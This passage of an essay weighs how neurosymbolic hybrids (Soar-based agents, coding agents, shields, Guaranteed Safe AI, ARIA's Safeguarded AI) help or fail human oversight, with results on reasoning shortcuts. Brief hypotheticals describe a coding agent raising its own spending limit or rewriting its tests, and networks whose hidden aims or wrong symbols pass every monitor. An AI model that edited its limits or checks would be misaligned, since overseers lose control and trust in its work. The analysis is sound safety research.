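A better model wouldn't remove the differences between the two architectures. For example, ACT-R needs extra rules to imitate Soar's substates. A translated program could count correctly but lose the impasses that an overseer wanted to watch. In the study, experts judged whether the logic had survived translation. That's feasible for a counting program, but for a large agent the experts would again have to read thousands of rules.

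### Designs that split fast and slow thinking

Some researchers want to integrate language models and symbolic systems more closely. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (Sun, 2024) starts from the psychological theory that people have two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. Sun thinks a language model can supply the intuition, while a symbolic part handles explicit reasoning and planning. He also wants the architecture to have built-in motives modelled on human needs, which he considers central to aligning it with human values.

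If those motives were explicit, an overseer would know where to look for what drives the system. But Sun also argues that training can give language models something like instincts, which he describes as fixed responses that don't involve explicit reasoning. These could influence behaviour without appearing among the explicit motives. The design would then have the same gap as OpenCog, whose explicit goals were only some of its goals.

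*A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture* (Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) divides the labour the opposite way. Language models produce both the fast and the slow thinking, and working memory holds entries that also exist as text. An overseer could follow the deliberation by reading these entries, but another language model would interpret each of them, as in agents that keep their plans in plain text. The proposal limits the model that selects actions to a set of valid ones, which is a modest symbolic check. Knowles and colleagues had not yet built the system.

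### Are coding agents already neurosymbolic?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining networks with symbols, and others say that coding agents are already neurosymbolic. A language model writes the code, and then compilers, interpreters, search tools and test programs, all of them symbolic, run it and return the results. This description seems right, and it supports Marcus's view that networks do better with symbolic help, but it doesn't establish whether that help makes them easier to oversee.

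Having the agent write code helps somewhat. An overseer can read the code, see exactly which commands the agent ran and run them again. If the stock agent writes a short program to calculate its order, the result will be more dependable than one the model works out without code.

But the network still selects what to run and how to use the result. An interpreter runs a harmful script as reliably as a harmless one. If the agent has permission to change the file containing its £500 limit, it can raise the limit with the same tools it uses for arithmetic.

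Tests can change this. Suppose people wrote the tests, the agent can't edit them, and no code goes into use until it passes. The agent is then the proposer in a proposer-and-checker system, although tests, unlike a proof, cover only some cases. If the agent can rewrite the tests, the overseer loses that protection. Two coding agents could therefore have the same parts but differ greatly in what an overseer can rely on, and calling both neurosymbolic would hide the difference.

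| Type of hybrid | What an overseer can check | What the overseer has to trust | What ability is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and checker | That a result satisfies a formal statement | The statement and the checker | Tasks that nobody can state formally |
| Shield | That each action leaves a way to stay safe | The specification, the model of the world and the sensors | Useful actions that carry too much risk, and more of them when data is scarce |
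| Soar agent with a language model | The current goal, and each suggestion before the agent uses it | The agent's perception and the person who says yes | Anything the agent can't understand, find or do |
| Coding agent | The code, the commands and their results | The model's choice of what to run, unless fixed tests can block it | Very little |

Developers have reason to prefer the hybrid in the last row, since it makes the model more capable and restricts it least. The other three take some decisions away from the network.

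One agent can also combine these types. A stock-ordering agent could keep its goal in Soar, ask a language model for suggestions, use a program with a Lean proof to calculate the order, and send every purchase through a shield. An overseer would then know what the agent was trying to do, that its calculations were correct, and that it couldn't overspend. But if the language model kept recommending Supplier A because of something in its training, the overseer couldn't find out why from any of these checks.

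## When a hybrid's symbols or specifications are wrong

A robot can pass every check a shield makes and still run someone over if the shield's symbols, world model or specification is wrong.

### How a symbol gets the wrong meaning

Suppose a hybrid decides whether a car should stop. A neural network turns the dashboard camera's picture into concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and fixed rules derive the action from those concepts. Labelling every concept in every picture is expensive, so developers usually train the network only on the final answer, "stop" or "go". Training then rewards any concepts that lead the rules to the right answer, even if they don't match the picture.

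Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use this example to explain reasoning shortcuts. In a reasoning shortcut, a hybrid gives right answers and obeys its rules while its symbols stand for the wrong things. The rule here is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports "red light" for both never makes a mistake:

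| In the street | Intended concepts | Shortcut concepts | Action either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Red light | red light | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | red light, pedestrian | red light | stop |

More pictures of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every combination. The network becomes dangerous when someone reuses it in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows running red lights in an emergency. The network reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on.

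Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) say in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the problem, that explanations and proofs go wrong too. If someone asked the car why it had stopped for a pedestrian, it would cite a red light that wasn't there. An engineer could also give a valid proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would protect nobody if "pedestrian" never became true.

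People tend to overlook this because in an ordinary logic program the programmer decides what each symbol means and uses it that way. In the hybrid, a symbol's name has no effect on training. The rules would work just as well if the symbols were renamed G1 and G2, as in McDermott's renaming test, so nothing makes the symbol "pedestrian" correspond to actual pedestrians.

### Counting the shortcuts

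The 2023 study gives a formal condition for when this can happen. Let g be what is really in the scene, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rules that turn concepts into an answer. The network fits its training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every scene g in the data.

In other words, the rules have to give the same answer for the reported concepts as for the true ones. The intended reading, α(g) = g, always meets this condition. Any other reading that meets it is a shortcut. The result assumes that each picture determines which concepts are present and that the concepts determine the answer.

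The car example has four scenes. The empty street must be read as "neither", the only combination that means "go". Each of the other three scenes can be read as any of the three combinations that mean "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to read the four scenes, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

The condition also shows how much a remedy helps. Suppose developers also train the network on the ambulance's rule, and a separate switch indicates an emergency. A red light alone now means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, and only the correct reading gives both answers. A scene with a pedestrian means "stop" in both cases, so the network can still misread the light there. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 readings. Three are shortcuts, but all four identify pedestrians correctly.

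Another remedy, called disentanglement, is to design the network so that each concept can depend only on its own part of the scene. If traffic lights cannot affect the output for "pedestrian" and pedestrians cannot affect the output for "red light", only the intended reading is left. This is easy when each concept has its own picture, as with two handwritten digits, but it looks much harder when a single street scene contains both pedestrians and traffic lights.

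### Right answers from wrong concepts

Marconato and colleagues measured the gap with F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall with both false alarms and misses. In the digit tests, a hybrid saw two handwritten digits and learned only from their sum or product. In the driving test, a hybrid chose among four actions using 21 concepts. The digit rows below are for one type of hybrid and the driving rows are for another.

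| Test | Score on answers | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, from 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Sums only, from a few digit pairs | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Sums and products of the same pairs | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving, trained on answers | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, trained on answers and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the first row, the hybrid got almost every sum right even though it misread almost every digit, so an overseer who tested only the sums would have approved it. Each training pair contained two even digits or two odd ones, so the network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right.

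The driving results are less clear-cut. A network trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3 on concepts, so the task was hard or the labels were poor. Training on answers alone therefore accounts for only about 21 points of the shortfall.

Missing data was part of the problem in the first row, but shortcuts also appeared when the training data included every combination of digits. Across three types of hybrid, between 83 and 100 per cent of the models that learned to add almost perfectly did so through a shortcut. Disentanglement cut this to zero, but in the tests in the table's digit rows, networks that were already disentangled still learned shortcuts.

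### What the remedies cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, and complete labels rule out every reading except the intended one. But people have to produce the labels, and they make mistakes. In the driving data, the labels on many pictures wrongly marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and the network learned to report those concepts as absent. Using the labels also lowered the score on the answers by about three points.

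Training on several tasks worked extremely well for digits, but it requires a second task that uses the same concepts under different rules, and data for that task. A car company could collect pictures of ambulances in emergencies, but it might not know which rule it will want to add in five years.

A third approach tries to make the network uncertain when the data don't determine what a symbol means. Many hybrids can't express the right kind of uncertainty, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the cause is the usual assumption that concepts are independent. When the car meets a lone pedestrian, for example, a suitably uncertain network would give a 50 per cent chance to "only a red light" and 50 per cent to "only a pedestrian". The rules derive "stop" from both. But if the network has to treat the two concepts as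 independent, giving each a probability of 0.5 leaves a 25 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that neither is present, in which case the rules derive "go". Training penalises that. The network can be sure of "stop" only by giving at least one concept a probability of 1, so it becomes confident about something the data don't determine.

If a network could output that either of two concepts might apply, an overseer could see which concepts need labels. One method in the 2025 overview is to train and run several networks, called an ensemble, and look for disagreement among them.

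The newest work mostly tries to find or reduce shortcuts without more labels. *Constraint-Based Analysis* studies how to tell whether a set of rules allows shortcuts at all, and how much computing that takes. An overseer could use such a test to find a risky set of rules before anyone trained a network on them. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put rules and constraints into a single matrix and found that how designers connect the rules to the network makes a critical difference. That doesn't quite contradict the overview's claim that a different architecture alone cannot prevent shortcuts. The overview's August 2026 version still lists finding an effective remedy that doesn't require heavy labelling as an open problem.

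Detecting a particular shortcut should take far less labelling than preventing all of them. A few hundred pictures of pedestrians with no red light would reveal that the car confuses the two. But someone has to think of collecting those pictures, and a system with 21 concepts has many more possible confusions to look for.

### Three parts of a guarantee

Suppose now that every symbol means what it should. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that developers of sufficiently risky AI should have to give a quantitative guarantee that it is safe. They think testing can't provide one, since testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts:

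- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

The warehouse robot's shield was a small version of this. Its world model was the map of dry and wet squares, its specification was to stay out of the stairwell, and the program that removed unsafe squares served as the verifier. The robot's controller could be any neural network, because the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network.

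Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. For world models, a trained simulator that nobody can read ranks low. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank above those. For specifications, one of the middle levels uses logic but lets neural networks define some of the concepts in it. That brings back the problem of reasoning shortcuts, because a proof that a car never hits a "pedestrian" would rely on the network's definition of the word.

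Other concepts are hard to define in any form. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a detailed model of how people act on advice and what happens to them afterwards. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful. Engineers have proved properties of this kind for agents with explicit beliefs, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that beliefs are hard to extract reliably from a black box. Their approach therefore still requires reading a network's beliefs unless people can specify the outcomes directly.

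### One wrong square

The obvious objection is that a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world if the model is wrong. On the warehouse floor, square C2 is wet and lies next to the stairwell. Suppose the person who drew the map marked it as dry. According to that map, a robot on C2 can always stay put, and a robot sliding from B2 into C2 comes to no harm, so the program would remove only the stairwell and classify the other 11 squares as safe. Its reasoning would be valid, but a single slide from C2 would send the robot down the stairs.

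The map would still be right about 11 squares out of 12, and if the robot rarely went near C2, its predictions would almost always be right. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a learned world model is safe.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that this gap rules out strong guarantees about AI in the physical world for the near future. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

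Biology is much harder to model. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA to order and must be unable to make anything harmful. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

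Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no faulty parts or hidden changes. Although a proof is easy to check, confirming that it applies to a particular machine may require taking the machine apart.

### Replies from the defenders

A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. One of their near-term examples was a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and checking an order against a list of dangerous sequences doesn't require simulating a body. The objection seems right. Checking against a list makes the guarantee much more practical but also weaker, because a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed would pass.

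Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued in the discussion under the essay that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever already exists. He was mainly concerned with infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak cryptographic keys.

Another participant agreed that a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but saw no way to prove that it would never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. The specification would have to cover every way the rest of the world can go wrong. I think the most useful distinction in this dispute is between protecting a system with known boundaries, which a proof can do, and proving that a system is harmless to everything outside its boundaries, which is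 much harder.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. An auditor can check the statement "C2 is dry" by inspecting the floor there. If the robot had learned to avoid the stairs by trial and error, there might be no such statement to check.

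They also suggest including the chance of error in the guarantee. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, the guarantee is only about 37 per cent over 10,000 steps. The true figure could be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. Even so, a guarantee for a system that runs all day needs a very small ε, and someone has to justify that value. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites recent research in which a learned model's error could be measured, and proposes agents that build a checkable symbolic model as they learn. The proposal is a plan for future research, with early results for some parts.

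One of their replies is less convincing. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only in the AI's weights, where no auditor could read it.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

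ARIA has since narrowed the programme. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA stopped funding specialised AI for writing models and proofs because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon be able to do the work. The agency moved the £18 million for that part into software tools for people and AI agents to write and check proofs. It then cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, its new director, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

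According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Work on some physical systems continues, including drug supply chains. The supply-chain team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes, which gives some idea of how much human work a world model takes, even for a bounded domain.

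ARIA has moved to the area where Dickson's argument is weakest, though not because of that argument. A program is already a system of symbols, so a model of it can be nearly exact, although the hardware underneath may still fail. Ammann cites a good precedent, an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter.

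AI has meanwhile become very good at finding proofs, as its recent results in mathematics show. Dickson expected AI to help with proving but doubted that it would soon help much with modelling the physical world or specifying harm. According to Ammann's thesis, as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people audit both, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

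### Which failures come into view

| What goes wrong | What an overseer can see |
|---|---|
| The AI proposes something that the specification forbids | The checker or shield rejects it and can log the attempt |
| The world model is wrong about something the sensors measure | A monitor can raise an alarm, though perhaps too late |
| The specification allows something harmful | A careful reader may notice, but no check fails |
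| A learned symbol has the wrong meaning | Nothing, until someone compares it with labelled examples or a new rule exposes it |
| The network has an aim that the specification doesn't cover | Nothing, as long as its proposals pass |

The second row depends on run-time monitoring, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for self-driving cars. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ. Suppose the map correctly shows square A2 as dry, but then someone spills water there. The robot tries to stay on A2 and slides to B2. The slide was impossible under the model, so the monitor raises an alarm. But the robot is now on a wet square, where even the backup system may not be able to stop it from sliding again.

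A reasoning shortcut can also make the monitor ineffective. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the rules, the proof and the monitor all rely on the same false report, so no inconsistency within the system reveals the mistake. A second detector could reveal it but, as with two monitors on a language-model agent, it helps much less if both tend to fail in the same cases. Two networks trained on the same "stop" and "go" answers could easily learn the same shortcut, so the second detector would need to be trained on concept labels, or use a different kind of sensor and be trained separately.
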